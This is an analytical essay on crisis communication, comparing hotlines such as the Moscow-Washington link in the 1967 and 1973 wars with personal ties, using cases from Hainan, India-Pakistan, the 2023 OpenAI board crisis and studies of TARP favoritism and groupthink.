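In 1962, even a letter between the Soviet and American leaders could take most of a day to arrive. The State Department's text of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) shows that a messenger brought Khrushchev's private letter of October 26 to the US embassy at 4:43 pm Moscow time. Embassy staff had to translate it and send it by coded telegram. The State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 pm Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after it reached the embassy.

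A hotline is meant to remove such delays. It is a standing link between governments or commands, and because it connects offices, it should work no matter who holds them. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958, before the missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev both showed interest, but negotiations stalled until the crisis made the need obvious. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on August 30.

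### What the two governments promised

The line was a teletype, which sends typed text, rather than the red telephone shown in movies. Each government wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Simon and Simon explain that officials chose text because a phone call could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The cable needed a backup, since a Danish bulldozer operator once cut it and a Finnish farmer plowed it up.

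In the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963), each government promised to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but not to use the line in a crisis, tell the truth on it or reply.

### The 1967 war

For almost four years, the two governments sent little over the line besides tests and New Year's greetings. On June 5, 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message at 7:47 am Washington time, and it arrived at 7:59. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. According to the website The Liberty Incident, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House when he learned where it ended. The reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), left at 8:57 and reached Moscow two minutes later.

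President Lyndon Johnson and Kosygin had exchanged letters before the war but did not meet until two weeks after it. Simon and Simon think the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, approved most or all of Kosygin's messages. Secretary of State Dean Rusk drafted Johnson's first reply by hand, and an adviser revised it. The messages therefore carried each government's authority but revealed little about either man.

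The line was most clearly useful on June 8, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty. Kosygin first heard of the attack from Johnson, over the hotline. He passed the news on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Without the message, Moscow might have misread American military movements near the ship.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, a collection of State Department records, gives the times of the exchange. The message left Moscow at 8:48 am Washington time and arrived at 8:52, and Johnson had it at 9:05. He approved a reply at 9:30, and it went out at 9:39. Transmission took only four of those 51 minutes, and most of the rest went on translating Kosygin's message and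 deciding what to say.

Kosygin's next message left Moscow five minutes after Johnson's reply went out, so he had probably approved it without seeing the reply. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson's messages were calming, but he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet toward the Syrian coast (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). By then Israel had taken the territory it wanted and was ready to stop. We can't tell how much Johnson's words, the ships and Israel's timing each contributed to the outcome.

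The hotline could also be faster than the diplomats it was supposed to help. On the night of June 5, the Politburo apparently decided to back a ceasefire and a troop withdrawal, but Kosygin's message saying so didn't leave until about ten hours later, and Johnson took another five hours to reply. By that evening, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a simple ceasefire with no withdrawal. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, later recalled that Kosygin wanted to get away from this deal, according to the Office of the Historian. Thompson thought American officials would have accepted the earlier terms, but they decided to take advantage of the deal made in New York. Simon and Simon instead read Kosygin's message that evening as confirming the deal. On either reading, the hotline had little effect on the negotiations.

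Personal contacts were slower still. On June 10, Moscow told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to sound out Raymond Garthoff of the State Department about how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. They had lunch too late to affect that day's decisions. Simon and Simon see it as a drawback of hotlines that leaders may act before slower and often richer information reaches them.

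### The 1973 war and the alert

By the next big Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, Washington and Moscow also had an unusually warm personal channel. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, dealt constantly with Ambassador Dobrynin. The National Security Archive's *TELECON Dobrynin/Kissinger* (1973) records a call on October 13 in which they use first names and Kissinger teases Dobrynin for not keeping in touch with "your old friends".

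On October 23, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes after the first copy arrived, promising to press Israel. The next day, Kissinger phoned Dobrynin with similar assurances and asked him to tell Brezhnev that the Americans were not playing games over "five mile advantages".

That night, a much more dangerous message arrived, apparently through Dobrynin rather than over the hotline. Brezhnev (1973), in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together, and said that if Washington refused, Moscow might have to consider acting alone. Kissinger decided the United States should reject the proposal in a way that would shock the Soviet leaders. American forces around the world went on alert, and officials didn't deliver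 Nixon's reply to the Soviet embassy until 5:40 the next morning.

| Soviet message | Route | Time until the American reply |
|---|---|---|
| June 5, 1967 | Hotline | 58 minutes |
| June 6, 1967 (evening) | Hotline | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| June 10, 1967 | Hotline | 47 minutes |
| October 23, 1973 | Hotline | 34 minutes |
| October 24, 1973 | Apparently Dobrynin | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| October 26, 1973 | Hotline | About 4 hours |

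The hotline would not necessarily have produced a faster answer on October 24. Kissinger could have phoned Dobrynin within minutes, but he wanted to make his point with the alert first. In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, Radchenko (2018) attributes the scare to bad crisis management rather than a Soviet plan to exploit the war. If so, years of friendly contact did not help Kissinger recognize that Brezhnev's letter was less menacing than it looked. He told a colleague that night that the Soviets were taking advantage of a president weakened by the Watergate scandal.

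On October 27, Nixon used the hotline to explain the alert. *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* quoted Brezhnev's threat and said that Washington had taken it seriously. A similar message on the night of October 24 might have made the alert unnecessary, though there is no way to know.

### Lines that nobody answers

Better equipment can't help if one side doesn't want to talk. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, heard about the collision at about 9 am. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), he recalls that the foreign ministry would not take his calls until about 9 pm, when it summoned him urgently.

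The two militaries had no dedicated phone line in 2001, but that wasn't the problem, since the embassy had the ministry's number. Admiral Dennis Blair, who then commanded US forces in the Pacific, learned at a later seminar that Beijing had received five conflicting reports from Hainan. Chinese participants told him that officials hadn't worked out what to do. A friend in the ministry might have told Prueher this in confidence, which would have been useful, but could not have given him an official answer before one existed.

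Prueher did have personal ties to draw on. As Blair's predecessor, he had hosted President Jiang Zemin in Hawaii. After he became ambassador, an aide to Jiang warned him that the foreign ministry might not always convey his views as he would like, and named two men close to the president. Prueher had tea with both before the collision, and during the talks he turned to them when he thought his message wasn't getting through. He thinks his warm relationship with Jiang helped, but adds that China wanted to host the Olympics, join the World Trade Organization and keep its largest trading partner. Those interests might have been enough to free the crew without personal ties, and we can't tell from his recollections 25 years later whether they were.

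Prueher's tie to Secretary of State Colin Powell more plausibly helped. They had worked together before, and Prueher told a Georgetown University podcast that Powell usually got him a decision from Washington within an hour or so. Even so, it took 11 days to agree on a letter that said "sorry" without admitting fault. According to Prueher, Chinese officials had privately said that the Americans could fly the plane out in late May. That offer lapsed after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld took over the negotiations from Powell and sent an envoy with a harder line.

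The United States and China set up a defense phone link in 2008 and agreed on a channel for AI incidents in 2026. But either government can decline a call even when the line works. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said China declined, and China's defense ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing was using its silence to express disapproval, so another phone line would not have helped.

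India and Pakistan are an even clearer comparison, because the same two offices refused contact and then accepted it within four days. Their directors general of military operations have a hotline and talk regularly. India's director, Rajiv Ghai, said that after India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, 2025, he tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart but was turned down. On May 10, after each side had hit the other's air bases, the Pakistani director asked for a call. India's foreign ministry said the request came through Pakistan's embassy because the hotline had technical trouble. The two men spoke at 3:35 pm Indian time and agreed to stop firing at 5 pm.

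The hotline helped arrange the ceasefire, but it didn't create the willingness to stop. American officials had been pressing both governments, though India denies that this produced the ceasefire. Once the governments were ready, two officers with authority over the fighting could arrange a time within an hour and a half. It helped that each knew exactly which office to call, though they did not need to be friends.

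### Calls that worry people at home

With personal contacts, it can also be unclear whom the caller speaks for. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021. Milley told the Senate that he had wanted to reassure Chinese officials because intelligence showed they were worried about an American attack. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in their book *Peril* that Milley reminded Li they had known each other for five years and promised to call him before any attack.

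Critics accused Milley of going behind the president's back. Milley replied that he had coordinated the calls with the defense secretary's office and that other officials had listened in, but the acting defense secretary at the time of the January call said he had not authorized it. No attack followed, and the calls may have calmed Li or made no difference. They would have been dangerous if Li had relied on a promise that Milley had no power to keep.

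A hotline reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The recipient can be sure which office sent a message, but not who decided what it should say, because aides can write in a leader's name. Miller reports that during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger and another aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow to "keep up the pressure".

### Does meeting in person build trust?

Some scholars argue that teletype messages leave out the most important information. Marcus Holmes, a political scientist, argues in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that people in the same room can read each other's intentions from expressions and gestures that a letter can't convey. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler goes further and argues that leaders of hostile states can form a bond that lets them take each other's reassurances seriously. His main example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev,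 who met repeatedly in the 1980s.

Others think interests and sacrifices explain these results. James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders have reasons to lie about their intentions, so a rival should believe only signals that a liar would lose too much by sending. On this view, Reagan had good reason to trust Gorbachev because the Soviet Union gave up missiles and withdrew troops, which it did because its economy was weak.

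Wheeler's best reply is that a costly action still needs interpreting. A troop withdrawal can look like a concession or like a trick to weaken an alliance, and a leader who knows the other may be more likely to read it correctly. This is plausible, but leaders usually choose to meet when relations are already improving, so it is hard to tell whether the meetings caused the trust. A useful test would compare how leaders who had met and leaders who hadn't interpreted the same concession. Leaders can also read each other correctly and still not control events. India's and Pakistan's prime ministers held a friendly summit in Lahore in February 1999, and within months their armies were fighting at Kargil.

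The two wars in the hotline's early record slightly favor skepticism that prior relationships help. Johnson and Kosygin avoided a clash in 1967 although they had never met. Kissinger and Dobrynin knew each other well, but the 1973 war still led to a nuclear alert. Two crises are far too few to show that acquaintance doesn't help, especially since the threat in 1973 came from Brezhnev, not from Dobrynin, who was the Soviet ambassador.

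### Offices and persons compared

| | Hotline | Personal contact |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to send, but often an hour or more to decide on a reply | Instant if the other person answers and can decide |
| Authority | Comes in the name of the leader or command | Depends on the person's access to the leader |
| Staff turnover | The line survives, though new staff must learn to use it | Weakens or ends when either person leaves |
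| Risk of freelancing | Lower, though aides may write the messages | Higher, especially without witnesses |
| Use between rivals | Needs no friendship, but either side can ignore it or use it to threaten | Can explain a silence or an odd phrase, but a sincere friend may be misinformed |

A hotline can replace a personal contact for conveying a short, urgent fact, such as the attack on the Liberty, and is usually better. For negotiation, Simon and Simon conclude that leaders exchanging written messages also need a less prominent channel where diplomats can bargain, as the two ambassadors at the United Nations did in 1967. Those diplomats need time together and some idea of what the other side can accept, but they don't have to be old friends.

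Hotlines also depend on some trust. According to an analysis Miller quotes, they work only if each side believes the other wants to resolve the crisis. Jiang told Prueher in Hawaii in 1997 that trust requires understanding, and understanding requires communication. On that view, governments should use their hotlines routinely in calm periods, so that the people at each end know how the other side works before they have to judge an alarming message. Governments also need a few contacts close to the other side's leader, like the two men Prueher had met for tea, in case the official channel goes silent or garbles their messages.

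## Testimony and documents from the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Unlike most of the directors who fired him, Altman had spent years dealing with OpenAI's staff, its investors and its main partner, Microsoft, and he kept those contacts after he was fired. He had other advantages too, so the case is weaker evidence for building relationships early than it looks.

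Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its original purpose as a charity. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, a former director and chief scientist, under oath on October 1, 2025, and a three-week trial followed in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, notes that the exhibits are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims.

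On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact with plenty of evidence (Fortune (2026)). The verdict therefore doesn't establish which witnesses were right about November 2023.

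### Whom each side knew

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive without asking investors. Brockman chaired the six-member board. The other members were Altman; Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the business and could veto a merger or a change in its structure, but it had no seat on the board.

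Altman had dealt with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, since 2016, when Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing power. By January 2023, they were texting about when to start charging for ChatGPT. The relationship had grown along with Microsoft's investment, which gave Nadella good reason to answer Altman's messages whether or not he liked him. It had also been strained at times. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning just a supplier of chips.

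The four directors knew one another less well. Sutskever testified that he had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. In October, Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea at least once. A few weeks later, Sutskever joined her in firing Altman.

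They came together over complaints about Altman's honesty. Robertson and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner testified Sutskever had approached her first. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". One or more of the other three directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it by disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

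Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The memo named other people who might know more, but Sutskever did not speak to them and knew of no other director who had. He said that doing so hadn't occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". In recorded testimony at the trial, Murati stood by her criticisms and said that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)), but she described her concerns as entirely about management.

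Murati was therefore the directors' main intermediary with the rest of the company's management. She also knew Nadella and Scott, and the directors wanted her to run OpenAI once Altman had gone. Their plan depended heavily on her, but they had not secured her support.

### Who learned of the firing, and when

The four directors signed the document removing Altman on November 16, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. GeekWire gives the order in which others found out:

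| Time (Pacific) | Who learned of the firing |
|---|---|
| Evening of November 16 | Murati, from the board |
| About 11:45 am, November 17 | Nadella and Scott, from Murati |
| Noon | Altman, from the board, and the public, from a blog post |
| 2 pm | OpenAI staff, at a company meeting |

The post said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers resigned that night. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

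Nadella testified that a director should have called him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that he could not get clear reasons from the board afterward (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The directors had told Murati less than a day ahead and left her to inform Microsoft. The short notice kept the plan secret from Altman, who Sutskever feared would make the discussions "disappear", but it also left the directors no time to persuade anyone.

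Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Someone with more friends among the staff might have predicted their reaction better, although Sutskever was the company's chief scientist and worked with them every day. Secrecy may have been the bigger problem, because he could hardly ask colleagues how they would react without revealing the plan.

### From the firing to the agreement

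At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the firing, he sent Altman a plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary and could file them on Monday morning. Altman and his colleagues could work there if they did not return to OpenAI.

The directors were also looking for help. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the idea than he was. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied arranging the call and disagreed that the other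 directors had supported a merger.

OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest a personal connection between Toner and Daniela Amodei. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, as had Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's link to the organization, and these connections don't establish who called whom. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Sutskever couldn't specify. One obvious obstacle was that Microsoft could veto a merger.

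Altman and the directors also negotiated through the weekend. D'Angelo tried to find an arrangement the board would accept, but Altman and Nadella told him his version wouldn't work. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati, who had tried to rehire Altman, texted him that things were "very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

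On Monday, employees were signing a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. More than 750 eventually signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. That day, Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, reported Nadella's view that "surprises are bad".

By Tuesday, Altman was discussing possible new directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith. A version of their texts published during the trial shows that Scott rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no" (GeekWire). Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial", but Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept this board. OpenAI announced the agreement that night.

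### What Altman could do without his office

Altman's case partly separates the effect of having contacts from the effect of being CEO, because he lost his position on Friday at noon. Within a day and a half, Microsoft had prepared a subsidiary for him. Murati was interim CEO over the weekend, and according to Field, she wrote most of the texts that she and Nadella exchanged in those days.

Nadella's offer to Altman is some of the best evidence from the crisis that relationships mattered. Altman did not have to explain who he was or persuade Nadella that he could lead a research team. A chief executive fired after a month in the job would probably not have received the same offer.

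But Altman was valuable to Microsoft apart from his friendships, because many of OpenAI's researchers seemed likely to follow him. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them all to "go to our competition", and that he wanted to "hang on to the band". Microsoft might have made the same offer to a chief executive whom Nadella disliked, if the researchers would have come too. Texts also leave out phone calls, so Nadella may have talked to Murati more than her messages suggest.

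### Five explanations for Altman's return

Each of the main explanations predicts something that the record can partly check:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's ties | People close to him act before anyone offers them anything | Brockman and several researchers quit on Friday |
| The share sale | Employees with the most shares to sell resist the most | No one has compared signatures with shareholdings |
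| Microsoft's leverage | The board gives in once Nadella backs Altman | It appointed Shear, then gave in after the staff letter |
| The thin explanation | People who hear the board's reasons side with it | Murati heard them and signed the letter |
| Legal advice | Directors stay vague even when details would win support | They stayed vague, but it isn't clear why |

The Friday resignations support the first explanation. Brockman and the researchers left before Microsoft had offered them anything, and quitting could have cost them money. But close ties to Altman don't explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, since both had helped bring about the firing. Sutskever testified that executives had warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that he didn't think destroying the company would serve its mission. He may have signed to save the company rather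 than out of loyalty to Altman.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Before the firing, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported on Saturday, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that the deal was in doubt. It was back on track as soon as Altman returned, and investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to The Information.

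Split equally among 750 people, that $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each. Nadella confirmed that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's team, matching their pay and the shares they had not yet earned, would have cost roughly $25 billion, or about $33 million for each person who signed the letter. So employees could afford to threaten to leave, whatever they thought of Altman. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own shares, but when he testified he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

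A researcher could separate loyalty from money by comparing employees who had few shares with those who had many, among people who had worked equally closely with Altman. If both groups signed the letter at the same rate and equally early, money would look less important. The 750 signatures alone can't separate the two motives, because people who liked Altman and people who wanted to protect their shares both had reason to sign.

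Microsoft's influence alone did not change the board's course. D'Angelo knew on Sunday that Nadella supported Altman, but the board still appointed Shear. It gave in only after most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, a threat Microsoft had made credible by promising to hire them together. Microsoft's leverage probably worked in combination with the employees' ties to one another, since each employee would find the job offer more attractive if they expected the others to accept.

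Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won", which fits most of what happened from Sunday night on, but not the Friday resignations. That conclusion also leaves out how little the directors did to gain support. On Sunday, they repeated, without giving examples, that Altman's lack of transparency had made it impossible to supervise the company properly. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation. Most employees had not heard the board's reasons for firing Altman, and their letter instead attacked the way the board had fired him, which they could judge.

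More detail might have persuaded some employees, but it didn't persuade Murati. She texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons", some of which had originally come from her. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to tell her team about her part in the decision, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made it look legitimate.

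Legal advice is the hardest explanation to test, because the exhibits and testimony described here don't include what the board's lawyers advised. Directors who expect a lawsuit have good reason to say little, and Altman's texts mention possible "crazy lawsuits" against him. If the lawyers told the directors to keep quiet, the board's thin explanation was partly a result of that advice and not a separate cause.

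Altman's ties best explain why the resistance began and Microsoft drew up its offer so quickly. The offer, the employees' financial interests and the board's silence better explain why the resistance grew to more than 750 people. Altman might have returned even without his long relationship with Nadella, since Microsoft would still have needed OpenAI's researchers, but the negotiations would probably have taken longer.

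### Whether the result was better

Altman's side coordinated faster than the directors, but that doesn't show his return was the better outcome. Employees kept their shares and colleagues, and Microsoft kept its partner, but the directors didn't get the chief executive they had wanted, one they could supervise. According to Sutskever, Toner told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. No one can know how OpenAI would have fared under Shear, or whether it would have survived.

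Altman's ties to Microsoft also affected who would supervise him. Nadella testified that he had objected to two board candidates because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety, but he said he did not think that was the problem.

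The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm partly agreed with Nadella, finding that concerns about product safety or security had not led to the firing. It blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The directors had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

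OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop (2024)), so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the complaints. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Altman had proposed them both as directors, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale on December 8, 17 days after the agreement to bring Altman back. Both the firing and the return came before anyone had fully investigated the complaints.

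## Studies of the costs: favoritism, groupthink and lost legitimacy

Altman's ties got him an offer from Microsoft within a day and a half, but they also gave Microsoft a say in who would supervise him. Ties can do harm in other crises too. An official who takes a friend's call first leaves a stranger waiting. Similarly, village councils in Tamil Nadu helped their own members and left Dalits and migrants worse off. Close colleagues may talk each other into a mistake, and people may see a rescue arranged among friends as illegitimate even if it works.

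### Firms that knew Timothy Geithner

At about 3 pm on Friday, November 21, 2008, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury secretary. The Treasury then had wide discretion over the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bailout fund Congress had approved in October. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) used share prices to test whether investors expected firms with ties to Geithner to benefit.

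They measured a firm's connections to Geithner in three ways: how often its executives appeared in his calendar at the New York Fed, how many of its people served with him on nonprofit boards and in business groups, and whether it was headquartered in New York City. Citigroup had the most meetings in the calendar, with 34.

They then calculated each firm's abnormal return, meaning the part of its share price change that the overall market doesn't explain. If a bank's shares usually rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent, they should rise 6 percent when the market rises 4 percent. If they rise 10 percent instead, the abnormal return is the extra 4 percent. Connected firms' abnormal returns were about 6 percentage points higher than those of other financial firms after the first full day of trading, and about 12 points higher after ten days.

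The government also rescued Citigroup that weekend, which could have raised similar banks' share prices. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore excluded Citigroup and the 10 percent of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. That left only 12 firms connected to Geithner by meetings and 8 by shared boards in the main comparisons. When they compared the 8 with unconnected firms whose shares had behaved similarly in the past, the first-day gain was only about 3 percent and no longer statistically significant. The three of those 8 with more than one link to Geithner gained about 10 percent, so the result depends heavily on a handful of companies.

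In January 2009, a Senate committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes, which gave investors reason to doubt that he would get the job. Over the next four trading days, the shares of firms he had met did 7.9 percentage points worse than other firms' shares. The connected firms' shares partly recovered on January 21, when the Wall Street Journal predicted that the Senate would confirm him. We would expect this if investors valued the connection, but the drop was often not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other differences between firms.

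Connected firms probably didn't gain just because investors welcomed an experienced crisis manager. Such a manager would also have helped unconnected banks of the same size, and connected firms had not gained unusually from the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG. Firms with ties to Lawrence Summers, Geithner's main rival for the job, didn't gain significantly from the news either. Shares in Goldman Sachs fell when President Bush nominated its chief executive, Paulson, during the boom of 2006.

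Acemoglu and colleagues think investors expected Geithner to turn to people he already knew, as most people do in an emergency, both for advice and to fill jobs. Almost all his key staff at the Treasury did have some earlier connection to him, and most came from Wall Street.

The share prices show what investors expected, not what Geithner intended or did. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign of corruption, and connected firms were no more profitable than others in 2009 and 2010. They suggest that investors may have been paying for protection against a worse collapse that never came, but this is hard to test. Geithner also met many of these executives because his job was to deal with banks, so investors may have valued his knowledge of the firms rather than his friendship with their executives.

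### Political connections and bailout money

In *The Politics of Government Investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) studied which banks got money from TARP's largest program, through which the Treasury bought shares in banks that applied. They traced 529 publicly traded firms, leaving out the giant banks that received money first. Of the firms traced, 424 applied and the government approved 337.

Firms were 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval if they had a director who worked, or used to work, at the Treasury or a banking regulator. Firms based in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee were 6.3 points more likely to win approval. Lobbying and campaign donations were also associated with higher approval rates, but of these connections, having such a director is the closest to a personal tie.

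Well-run banks might both attract former regulators and deserve the money. To check this, Duchin and Sosyura looked at banks that had such a director in 2006 and 2007 but no longer did. These banks had no significant advantage, which suggests that having the director at the time mattered more than being the kind of bank that hires one.

Connected banks also did worse afterward. The most connected 25% of recipients had share returns 1.4 percentage points lower per quarter than the least connected 25%, after adjusting for how the two groups had done before. This counts against the idea that officials used their contacts to pick sounder banks. But the Treasury wanted to stabilize the financial system, not to earn the highest return, and Duchin and Sosyura acknowledge that share prices don't capture that kind of benefit. Li (2013) also found that connections helped banks get TARP money, but that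 the money significantly increased lending. So favoritism may have misdirected some of the money without defeating the program's purpose.

*Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* found that politically engaged banks were more likely to get TARP money and got it earlier. Their ties seem to have sped up aid to them, which could happen even if the program as a whole moved no faster.

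These statistics can't establish intent. A former regulator on the board might have helped a bank fill in its application properly, or an official might have done an old colleague a favor. Duchin and Sosyura didn't have the data on each stage of the review that they would have needed to distinguish the two. Akin and colleagues found a more suspicious pattern at connected banks, where share purchases by insiders were associated with larger price rises when the bank's bailout was later announced. There was no such association at unconnected banks. Insiders at connected banks may have known about the bailouts in advance, though the pattern doesn't show who told them.

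Evidence about intent has to come from individual cases. In December 2008, OneUnited, a troubled Boston bank, received about $12 million under TARP. Barney Frank, the Massachusetts congressman who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the law to help the bank and recommended it to regulators. OneUnited then missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010. Frank plainly meant to help a bank in his home state, which many voters would consider part of his job, but his statement doesn't show why the Treasury approved the application.

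### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

Favoritism harms outsiders, but close ties might also lead a group to make worse decisions. In April 1961, CIA-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. *Lessons Unlearned* (Warner, 1998) describes how the invasion ended on April 19, with the exiles' commander pleading by radio for supplies and air cover as Castro's tanks approached.

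The psychologist Irving Janis begins *Groupthink* with President Kennedy's question about approving the plan: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis blamed groupthink, a desire for agreement so strong that members of a group stop criticizing its plans. He argued that stupidity was not the cause, because the advisers included some of the most talented people in the history of the American government.

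In a critical article, *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) sets out Janis's model. Groupthink requires a fairly close-knit group, but closeness alone does not cause it. It is more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favorite plan, it has no methodical way of making decisions, or its members are too alike. Stress makes it more likely still. Members then feel invulnerable, keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. As a result, they consider few alternatives, ignore risks and make no backup plan.

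Later writers have offered other explanations for the Bay of Pigs. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* attributes the failure to Kennedy's dismantling of the formal staff system he had inherited. For *Ships in the Night* (2009), the historian Piero Gleijeses studied newly declassified documents and interviewed people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. He concluded that poor service from Kennedy's young staff was only part of the reason, and he thinks the CIA and the White House also misunderstood each other. If so, closer ties between the two might have prevented the invasion.

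Janis's own counterexample also makes closeness an unlikely cause of the poor decisions over the Bay of Pigs. He considered the Cuban missile crisis a model of good decision-making, yet Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and Robert Kennedy advised the president in both cases. By the missile crisis, they had worked together for another 18 months, so they were probably closer.

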